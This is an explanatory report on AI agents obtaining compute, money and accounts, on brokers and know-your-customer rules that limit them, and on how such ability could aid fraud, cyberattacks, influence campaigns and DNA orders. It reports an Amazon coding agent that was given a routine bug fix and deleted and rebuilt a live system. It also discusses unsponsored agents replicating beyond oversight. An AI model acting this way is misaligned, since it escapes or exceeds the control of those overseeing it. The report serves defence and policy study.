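A sponsor has to limit what a rented server can access as well as its price. A cloud server often has its own identity, which lets programs on it open files or call other services without a password. Of two servers with the same price and processors, one might be able to read only a single folder, while the other could delete the company's customer records. Amazon and Google already require a separate permission to attach such an identity to a server. Zhu and Wang, who described the $20 machine that came with administrator credentials, propose a general version of this rule that would also cover API keys, subscriptions and newly created agents.

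In one design, a program called a broker sits between the agent and the providers. The agent proposes a purchase, and the broker reserves the money and places the order. Whatever the provider delivers goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it. The broker queries the provider for the resource's actual capabilities and releases it only if they are within the task's limits. The agent receives a reference to the resource instead of its credentials, so the broker can check every later use.

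The broker also considers what the agent already has. A sponsor might allow an agent either to read sensitive data or to publish on the internet, but not both, because an agent that could do both could leak the data. Another sponsor might allow only one helper agent. A spending limit would not stop the agent from signing up for four free helpers under four names, but the broker counts all four towards that limit of one.

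Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 constructed cases, twelve for each of five kinds of resource. It accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, 25 of them at activation, five at delivery and ten at use. A separately written checker reached the same decision in every case and rejected all 89 records in a tampering test. Six simpler checks, which tested only features such as the price or the scope of a login permission, accepted all 60 cases.

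The last result follows from how the cases were built, since every one satisfied the conditions that the simpler checks could test. It shows that a check on the purchase can miss a dangerous resource, but it does not measure how often real spending controls do so.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers sent 18 requests through client software from two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The broker controlled containers, which are isolated software environments, on a local computer. Both harmless requests ran to completion, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. However, no AI model chose the requests, and the experiment did not involve a cloud provider.

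The guarantees hold only if everything passes through the broker. They don't cover an agent with unrestricted command-line or network access, which many coding agents have. A provider that displays a new key directly to the agent would also defeat the quarantine.

Missing information is another obstacle. Zhu and Wang searched each of 32 excerpts from public specifications and tests for the 39 pieces of information the broker needs. Of the 1,248 possible entries, 1,230 were unavailable. A sponsor therefore couldn't use the broker with today's services until providers described much more precisely what they deliver. Speed is a smaller concern, since a complete check typically took about two milliseconds, excluding storage and network delays.

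### Buying tokens or renting processors

An agent that buys a model's output by the token doesn't need a large machine of its own, but every step it takes depends on its account with the model provider. If the provider closes the account, the agent has to find another supplier or stop.

This dependence could help investigators. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners, who had the most confidence in monitoring traffic to the small number of cloud providers that run leading models. Unusual bills and purchases of compute could also provide evidence. Most of these records belong to private companies, so outside investigators would need an agreement or legal powers to see the most useful ones. An agent that runs its own model leaves fewer of these traces.

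To run its own model, an agent needs the weights. Some developers publish theirs for anyone to download, subject to a licence, but the developers of the strongest models generally keep them private. Unless somebody leaked or stole the weights, an agent built on one of those private models would have to switch to a published model, which would probably be weaker. The agent could keep its instructions, notes and wallet keys, but the new model might be worse at the work that pays for its computing power.

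Large models also need several processors at once. A model with 400 billion parameters, the numbers in its weights, takes up about 400 gigabytes if each parameter occupies one byte. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least five H100s to hold its parameters, plus memory for the text it is processing. Providers commonly rent H100s in servers of eight.

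Prices depend on the provider, contract length and current demand, but $2 to $3 an hour for each H100 is a reasonable working range. At those rates, a server with eight H100s costs $384 to $576 a day, or about $140,000 to $210,000 a year. The table compares the lower daily figure with what agents have reportedly taken in.

| Source of income | Per day | Share of $384 | Costs not yet deducted |
|---|---|---|---|
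| Café in Stockholm, first two weeks | $286 | 74% | Food, rent, wages, model |
| Andon Market, first five months | $130 | 34% | Stock, rent, wages, model |
| Best result on Vending-Bench 2, simulated | $44 | 11% | Restocking, model |
| Blogging agent, according to a LinkedIn post | $29 | 8% | Model and other running costs |

None of these would pay for the server, even before other expenses. The $50,000 that Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal would have paid for 87 to 130 days of it.

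Freelance work looks more promising in theory. Nobody paid for Claude Fable 5's projects on the Remote Labor Index, but the accepted ones were worth an average of roughly $45 to $95 per attempt. At that rate, four to nine attempts a day would match the lower rent. However, an agent couldn't lawfully run that model on its rented server, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights.

For a single agent, buying tokens is much cheaper than renting a server. At the reported cost of about a dollar an hour for MiniMax M2.5, running continuously costs $24 a day, a sixteenth of the price of the cheaper server. The model provider can charge so little because many customers share its machines, whereas a lone agent would leave most of a large server idle. If twenty copies of an agent shared a server, each would cost $19 to $29 a day. Renting makes more sense for a group of agents than for one,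 so an agent would probably have to earn well while buying tokens before it could afford to become independent of the model provider. A smaller model that fits on one H100 would cost $48 to $72 a day but would probably also earn less.

### KYC for compute

Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require know-your-customer checks for customers who use enough compute to train a leading AI model. The provider would verify the company and its owners, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. It would estimate the number of calculations from the processor-hours it already bills for, so it wouldn't need to look at the customer's data. The provider might warn customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and it would cut off access for any who reached the threshold without completing the checks.

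In a footnote to their proposal, Egan and Heim consider an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks compute to copy itself. They want providers to ensure that customers are legitimate legal entities, partly to prevent this. But their main threshold would almost never apply to such an agent. They suggest initially setting it at about the compute used to train GPT-4, which outside estimates put at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so a server with eight of them would take around 80 years to reach the threshold at full speed.

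The proposal also leaves out compute used to run models, because it is meant to oversee model development. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has a similar aim and proposes requiring providers to log usage and refuse unverified customers compute above a threshold, which could help governments pause the training of frontier models. An agent that only needs to keep an existing model running could stay far below that threshold.

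Egan and Heim suggest covering small customers with light checks on everyone who rents cloud infrastructure, and a full investigation only above the threshold. This would fill much of the gap, but it weakens their argument that the scheme would be cheap, which assumes that only a few customers of a few large providers would be affected. Banks check every customer, and the wider financial industry spent an estimated $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in the United States in 2022. Light checks on cloud customers should cost far less, although a small hosting company might still find them expensive.

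### What US law requires

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule close to the light version, which would require US providers of rented computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers, whatever the size of the order. According to BIS, the department's export-control bureau, the rule would also apply to foreign resellers. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* says providers would also have to report foreign customers' transactions that could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity.

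The identity rule would therefore apply to small rentals, but it would do little about an agent using an American sponsor's account. An agent without a sponsor has no nationality, so the provider would probably have to turn it away or ask for documents it doesn't have.

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which is based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the rule. The other, on malicious cyber activity, dates from Trump's first term.

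In November 2026 Commerce instead used export controls to restrict remote access to advanced chips. The new rule took effect on 19 November, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). It requires suppliers to have a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so a server with eight H100s is about 1% of the limit.

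The rule still means that data centres that want chips will have to find out who owns their large customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A separate rule, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, allows certain chip exports to China only if the recipient runs its own know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote access.

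The November rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers that is not yet law. Yet National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. If BIS already had this power, it is hard to see why it would have supported the bill.

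### Checks by AI developers

AI developers can identify their customers before a law requires it. In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its API. One ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, which made it harder for one person to open many accounts.

A developer's verification of customers who buy tokens covers agents that compute thresholds miss, because even a customer buying a few dollars' worth has to pass it. But it applies only to that developer's models. If another company resells access to them, the developer may know the reseller but not the final customer. Verification also doesn't affect anyone who already has a copy of a model's weights, and an agent whose sponsor has completed it can keep using the account unsupervised.

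### Privacy, cost and evasion

Broad identity checks would make hosting companies store passport details and home addresses, which thieves could steal. Some customers, such as journalists in repressive countries, also have good reasons to stay anonymous. Egan and Heim address a different privacy concern, noting that providers can count processor-hours without reading customers' code or data. They concede that strict US rules could drive customers who value privacy to providers in other countries, so they want the United States to persuade its allies to adopt similar checks.

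Industry groups also questioned the 2024 proposal. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal of stopping foreign attackers from using American servers but argued that flaws in the proposed measures would make them ineffective. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' certifications when reporting on AI models. That would save providers work and keep them out of customers' data, but a dishonest customer could submit a false certification.

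Customers may also split a large project among several accounts or providers to stay below a threshold, as some bank customers did to avoid reports on transactions over $10,000. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to detect this, although US competition law may restrict what rivals can tell one another. Sharing information would do little to detect an agent whose whole project fits on one small server.

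The 2024 proposal offered an alternative to identity checks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* examines an exemption for providers that run good programmes against abuse. Membership of a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing would count in a provider's favour. Such programmes might work better against harmful agents than passport checks because they monitor what accounts are doing. They could detect an agent that misuses its sponsor's account, or one that took over a machine without paying. However, an exempt provider may not know whom to contact when it finds abuse.

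### Paying with cryptocurrency

Some providers of servers and model access accept cryptocurrency. If a customer pays from a self-custodied wallet, the provider can't rely on a bank to have identified them. The provider also has less commercial reason to check who they are, because a prepaid transfer can't bounce and the customer can't reverse it. Legal requirements to identify customers would therefore matter more for these providers than for those that take cards and already worry about fraud.

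A provider can still ask for identification from a customer who pays in cryptocurrency, and transfers on a public ledger can help investigators trace the money. Cryptocurrency also doesn't make the processors cheaper or increase the agent's income.

Xu goes further and proposes removing the conventional cloud provider. Owners of processors would list their machines on a blockchain, agents would bid for them from their own wallets, and smart contracts would allocate the machines and release the payments. The proposal does not show that agents can obtain compute this way. Even if the system worked, each machine's owner could still switch it off.

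## What economic ability adds to fraud, cyberattacks, influence campaigns and biological threats

Fraudsters, hackers, propagandists and AI agents trying to run without a sponsor all need some of the things a bakery needs: an email address, a website, a server and a way to pay. If agents get better at obtaining these, several kinds of harm could become easier at once, even if the agents learn nothing new about hacking or biology. How much this matters depends on how hard it is for people to get the same things today.

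### The argument in numbers

In a simple model, a project succeeds with probability s × e, where e is the chance of getting the money, accounts and machines it needs, and s is the chance that everything else works once they are in place. If e rises from 0.1 to 0.8 (invented numbers), every project becomes eight times as likely to succeed, whatever its s.

Suppose a human accomplice can already supply the same resources with probability 0.7. If the group uses whichever route is better, e rises only from 0.7 to 0.8, a factor of about 1.14. If it can try both routes and they fail independently, e rises from 0.73 to 0.94, a factor of 1.29. The argument is therefore strongest for agents without sponsors and weakest for well-funded groups, which can pay someone to rent the server.

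Even an eightfold increase can leave the chance of success very small. If a project needs a rare skill and s is only 0.001, the chance rises from one in 10,000 to eight in 10,000. If nobody involved has the skill, the chance stays at zero.

The model also leaves out cost, which can matter more than e. A fraud ring with $10,000 could pay for 50 attempts if an accomplice sets up each one for $200, or 500 if an agent does it for $20. With s at 0.1, the ring can expect 3.5 successes with accomplices and 40 with agents, although e is nearly the same in both cases. Lower costs help criminals who repeat a small crime many times much more than they help someone planning a single attack. More attempts also give banks and hosting companies more chances to notice.

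Finally, the model uses one e for every project, whereas the sellers ask very different questions.

| Kind of project | What someone has to buy or register | Who checks the buyer | Who usually supplies it today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | Ads, phone numbers, websites, accounts to receive money | Ad platforms, phone companies, hosts and, most strictly, banks | Criminals and people who lend them accounts |
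| Cyberattack | Web addresses, servers, access to AI models | Registrars, cloud providers, AI developers | The attackers, or a victim whose accounts they steal |
| Influence campaign | A website, social media accounts, sometimes ads | Registrars and social media platforms | The campaign's operators |
| Biological threat | Synthetic DNA, equipment, laboratory space | DNA sellers and sometimes a biosafety officer | A person with access to a laboratory |
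| Agent without a sponsor | Compute or model access, a way to be paid | Cloud providers, AI developers, exchanges | Nobody, by definition |

### Payment fraud

Scammers need a way to reach victims and somewhere to receive the money. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scams that reached people through text messages, fake job offers and social media ads. One group looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine, and replied to their posts about golf. The scammers used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and less obviously foreign. Better messages get more victims to reply, but they don't give the scammers a bank account to receive the money.

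Criminals often solve that problem with money mules, people who let others move stolen money through their accounts. Mules have already passed the bank's identity checks, so an agent that is good at filling in application forms adds little to e here, though it could make a fraud ring cheaper to run by doing the ring's correspondence and bookkeeping.

Criminals can also pay for things in other people's names. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who was using Claude to help develop an online shop for stolen payment-card records. The shop's web address imitated the French national police, and customers reached it through the messaging service Telegram. A buyer may be able to use a stolen record to rent a server until the cardholder or the bank notices.

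In fraudulent employment schemes, people typically use false identities to get remote jobs. Both OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and HSToday's *Report Details How Cybercriminals Are Exploiting AI for Extortion, Fraud, and Ransomware* mention such schemes. The person supplies a face for the interview and an account for the salary, while the AI helps with the application and the work. An agent without a sponsor may be able to do the work but has nobody to appear at the interview.

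### Cyberattacks

A state-backed group used AI for some of the purchasing in a spying campaign that Anthropic disrupted. The group built AI workflows that researched and registered web addresses and set up the hosting for phishing emails. People stepped in mainly to refine the workflows' instructions. The campaign targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe. Anthropic's evidence was consistent with earlier public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

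A state intelligence service can already buy web addresses and servers, so its e was probably close to 1 before it used AI. AI made it faster. When security software detected the group's malware, its agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected, then placed it on disposable servers. Hackers whose tools were blocked used to need days of work to recover, and automation removes much of that work.

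Other attackers avoided some purchases by stealing. Anthropic also disrupted several suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One used ten rented Amazon servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for credentials. The operators stole AI API keys from victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. With a stolen key, an attacker needs neither an account with the AI developer nor money for inference, and the victim presumably gets the bill. An attacker in the same investigation claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws, from companies the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

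Most of the improvement documented in these cases is in skill (s). CyberScoop (2026) summarises the report as saying that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk actors now stand out for how they orchestrate their tools rather than for technical skill. In the model, improvements in skill and in access to resources (e) multiply, so a lone hacker whose s rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while e rises from 0.1 to 0.8 becomes 32 times as likely to succeed.

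But few lone hackers start with an e as low as 0.1, because renting a small server takes little more than a payment card. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes the cyber cases under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". Such attacks can still do a lot of damage. In one breach, an attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

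AI's part in such operations seems to be growing. In October 2025, OpenAI found that attackers were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025). By September 2026, Anthropic said AI had directly carried out or orchestrated most of the operations it described. People still chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. The two companies see different users, and Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so their findings can't show how common it has become for AI to run these operations.

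### Influence campaigns

A covert influence campaign needs a website and social media accounts that look independent. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that set up a research institute called the "International Burke Institute". The institute had a website registered in February 2025, a street address in Israel and an index of national sovereignty that favoured Russia. It claimed famous scholars as its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to these experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet.

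The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts and replies for X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also used it to generate logos for a dozen Telegram channels. OpenAI does not serve users in Russia, so the operators hid their location. OpenAI's models did not produce the articles and country reports on the website. OpenAI describes AI as a supporting tool within a larger effort.

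The campaign had little trouble getting accounts but more trouble getting readers. Its typical posts received few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. In the model, such a campaign might have an e of 0.95 and a low s. Raising e to 1 would improve its chances by about 5%, while more persuasive content or a larger audience could improve them much more.

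An agent could still help keep the accounts running, which takes a lot of tedious work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation whose users asked for code to log in automatically and manage interactions on several social media platforms. Automating this work would let the same staff run more accounts. However, platforms look for coordinated accounts, and a thousand run by copies of one model may be easier to link than a thousand run by different people.

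### Orders of biological material

The most important purchase for many biological threats is synthetic DNA, which companies make to a customer's design. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, compares it with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, such as sales of laboratory equipment, and finds none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen depends on synthetic DNA, and an order shows who the customer is and what they want to make.

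A typical order for a gene-length piece of DNA costs $70 to $210, so an agent's ability to earn money would barely help it buy one. Whether the seller accepts the customer matters much more.

Careful sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA compare each ordered sequence with known dangerous ones and check the customer. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules and guidance from 2024 and finds that they largely agree that sellers should verify every customer's identity. If an order contains a sequence of concern, meaning one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, sellers should also verify that the customer is a legitimate researcher with a legitimate use for it.

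An agent with a mailbox and a payment card might get through the first stage with some sellers. Carter and colleagues note that it is still unsettled whether a working email address is enough for a new customer who orders harmless DNA. The second stage is far harder because the seller may ask for publications, a profile on an institution's website, a video call or a biosafety officer's signature. British guidance and the industry's own protocol also call for a government-issued ID. An agent can't honestly supply most of this unless it works for a real laboratory and can rely on that laboratory's reputation.

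The guidance already has a rule that could cover such agents. It allows for the customer and the end user being different people, and recommends that companies that resell DNA confirm they have verified the end user. A seller could reasonably ask a laboratory's purchasing agent for the same confirmation.

Not every seller follows the guidance, and the United States has no general requirement to screen. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. Both figures can be right, because large companies handle a disproportionate share of orders and some providers screen without announcing it.

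MIT researchers reported that their disguised test orders got past nearly all the DNA screening in use in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Other specialists disputed the method, but IFP says that unpublished studies support the general conclusion that screening is inadequate. The people who wrote the IFP piece worked on one of those studies, and their employer funds work on DNA screening.

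Newer results are more encouraging about checks on sequences than about checks on customers. *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports monthly tests in which sellers label sequences as dangerous or safe. By July 2026 the median seller caught about 97% of the dangerous ones. Sellers know they are being tested, and those who take part are probably more careful than those who don't.

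NIST also placed twelve real orders containing fragments of viral DNA. Nine led to some follow-up with the customer. The other three went ahead without any, for which NIST gives three possible explanations: the seller didn't screen the order, judged the sequence safe, or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Three out of twelve is not a failure rate, because recognising a legitimate customer would be a success for customer screening. The exercise also doesn't show how often sellers would turn away an impostor, because NIST was a legitimate customer.

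Someone who obtained the DNA would still need to know what to do with it. IFP describes a trial, which its authors helped to fund, in which 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks. Those with access to AI models from mid-2025 did not do substantially better than the control group on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but they did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks, and models have improved since then. For novices, s therefore probably remains the main limit for now. For a trained biologist at a university, both s and e may already be high, and an agent that can place orders would hardly change either.

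### Agents with no human behind them

An agent without a sponsor, the kind METR considered in its analysis of rogue replication, has the most to gain from economic ability because it has no accomplice to supply what it lacks. In the model, this is the case with an eightfold improvement.

An agent with money could also hire accomplices for tasks it can't do itself, such as receiving a parcel. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform on which agents can hire people for physical tasks, and imagine an agent that recruits couriers to sell drugs. But each person hired may become suspicious, keep the goods or talk to the police. The drug-dealing agent is a thought experiment, so it provides little evidence about how likely such a business is to last.

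Some of the risk from agents doesn't depend on economic ability. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish an agent that escapes and acquires its own resources from one that an institution has legitimately deployed and that goes beyond its intended role. They consider the second more urgent to monitor because agents already have the abilities it requires. Their example is an Amazon coding agent that was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent didn't need to buy anything or open an account because Amazon had already given it access.

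### Shared checkpoints as shared defences

If several kinds of harm depend on the same purchases, a stricter check on those purchases hinders all of them. In the model, lowering e from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts every project's chance of success to a quarter. This is a good reply, but it has the same weakness as the original argument. Checks that are stricter only for agents barely hinder a group with a human accomplice, so the checks have to stop the accomplice too.

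Screening also has to stop an applicant who tries again elsewhere. Suppose ten sellers each independently reject a dishonest applicant 80% of the time. An applicant who approaches all ten has an 89% chance of being accepted by at least one. If the first seller to refuse warned the others, and they all acted on the warning, the chance would fall to 20%. Sharing information can therefore improve security more than making each check a little stricter.

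Little information currently passes between sectors. US banks report suspicious customers to the government, but these reports are confidential, so a hosting company that serves the same customer normally won't hear of them. Cloud providers have to be careful about what they tell competitors. DNA sellers mostly check customers separately, and efforts to build a clearinghouse that could recognise an order split among several sellers are at an early stage, according to IFP. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* explains that this is difficult because sellers would have to track orders across the whole industry without revealing their customers' research, which is often commercially valuable.

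AI developers share more information than most companies. Anthropic says it passed intelligence from its cases to authorities and industry partners where appropriate. OpenAI investigated some AI-generated social media posts and ended up exposing the whole Burke Institute. But OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several companies' models, so each developer may see only part of it.

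Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines network traffic, billing records and compute purchases to look for agents without sponsors. The cloud and API companies that can see this data are generally not the ones looking for AI systems out of control. Bollinger and colleagues judge that detecting an agent that copies itself across providers is hardly feasible from outside, but would be highly feasible for a regulator with access to the companies' data. They want formal agreements for these companies to share data with independent monitors.

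Screening DNA orders can work even if some sellers don't do it. IFP describes a model, developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, in which a person trying to buy dangerous DNA may give up, find a careless seller, get caught or try again. In the model, raising the share of sellers that screen from 10% to 20% hardly helped, but the benefit grew quickly above 50% to 60%. IFP recommends a target of 80%. Much of the benefit comes from deterrence, because a buyer who can't tell which sellers screen risks a police investigation with every order. IFP compares this with hidden tracking devices in cars, which sharply reduced theft in some American cities although fewer than 2% of cars had one.

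Deterrence may work less well on an agent than on a person. An agent without a sponsor can't go to prison, and it may lose only a few tokens and an email address when a DNA order is refused. Partial screening of orders would then protect less against agents than against people, and protection would depend more on refusing dangerous orders. However, a hired accomplice can still fear the police, and someone has to receive the DNA at the delivery address.

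### What stricter checks cost lawful customers

Checking a DNA customer by hand costs about $14, compared with $1.18 with the help of AI, according to a study by Acelas and colleagues summarised in *AI-Assisted Customer Screening for DNA Synthesis Orders* (2026). For a first order of $70 to $210, this reduces the cost of the check from 7–20% of the price to less than 2%. On 41 customer profiles, the best model passed 90% of the checks, compared with about 80% for human screeners, and people still made the final decision.

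It is harder to avoid rejecting or delaying legitimate customers. Carter and colleagues report that researchers in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses even when they work at well-known universities. Some highly regarded laboratories have no formal process for approving research, so nobody there can sign the form. Start-ups and community laboratories may have no publications to show. AI doesn't remove these differences. The models Acelas and colleagues tested missed more warning signs in the email addresses of Chinese customers, largely because many Chinese researchers use personal accounts.

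Battelle's *What are the Components of an Effective Biosecurity Customer Screening Protocol?* lists the US health department's warning signs, which include an unclear identity and an unusual method of payment. An agent that paid from a self-custodied wallet would probably trigger both. A small foreign company that has trouble getting a bank account might also trigger both, so the department recommends follow-up questions.

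For DNA, the benefits of checking may well justify these costs. British and RAND Europe researchers, cited by IFP, estimate that mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, or £150 million a year after costs. The estimate depends on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody can know with much confidence. But pandemics are so expensive that even a very small reduction in the chance of one is worth a lot. In the United States, The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* supports a bill that would make screening compulsory. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, an open letter, also asks sellers to keep records that investigators could use.

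The same reasoning doesn't justify equally strict checks on everyone who rents a server or opens an email account. Far more people do these things, hardly any of them are planning harm, and an order for a small server reveals much less about its purpose than a DNA sequence does. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, making fully automated transactions more expensive and requiring proof of a human in sensitive settings. Higher prices would also burden the bakery's harmless agent. Monitoring would probably affect it less, since it needs only one small server.

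Biologists now have to prove their legitimacy separately to each DNA company. IFP proposes a single credential that they could use with many companies, and suggests that AI platforms could accept it too. It would also let investigators notice suspicious patterns across several sellers. But a thief or a researcher's own AI agent that gained control of the credential could use it with every seller that accepts it, so sellers would need a way to cancel it quickly and to ask the researcher directly about any dangerous order.
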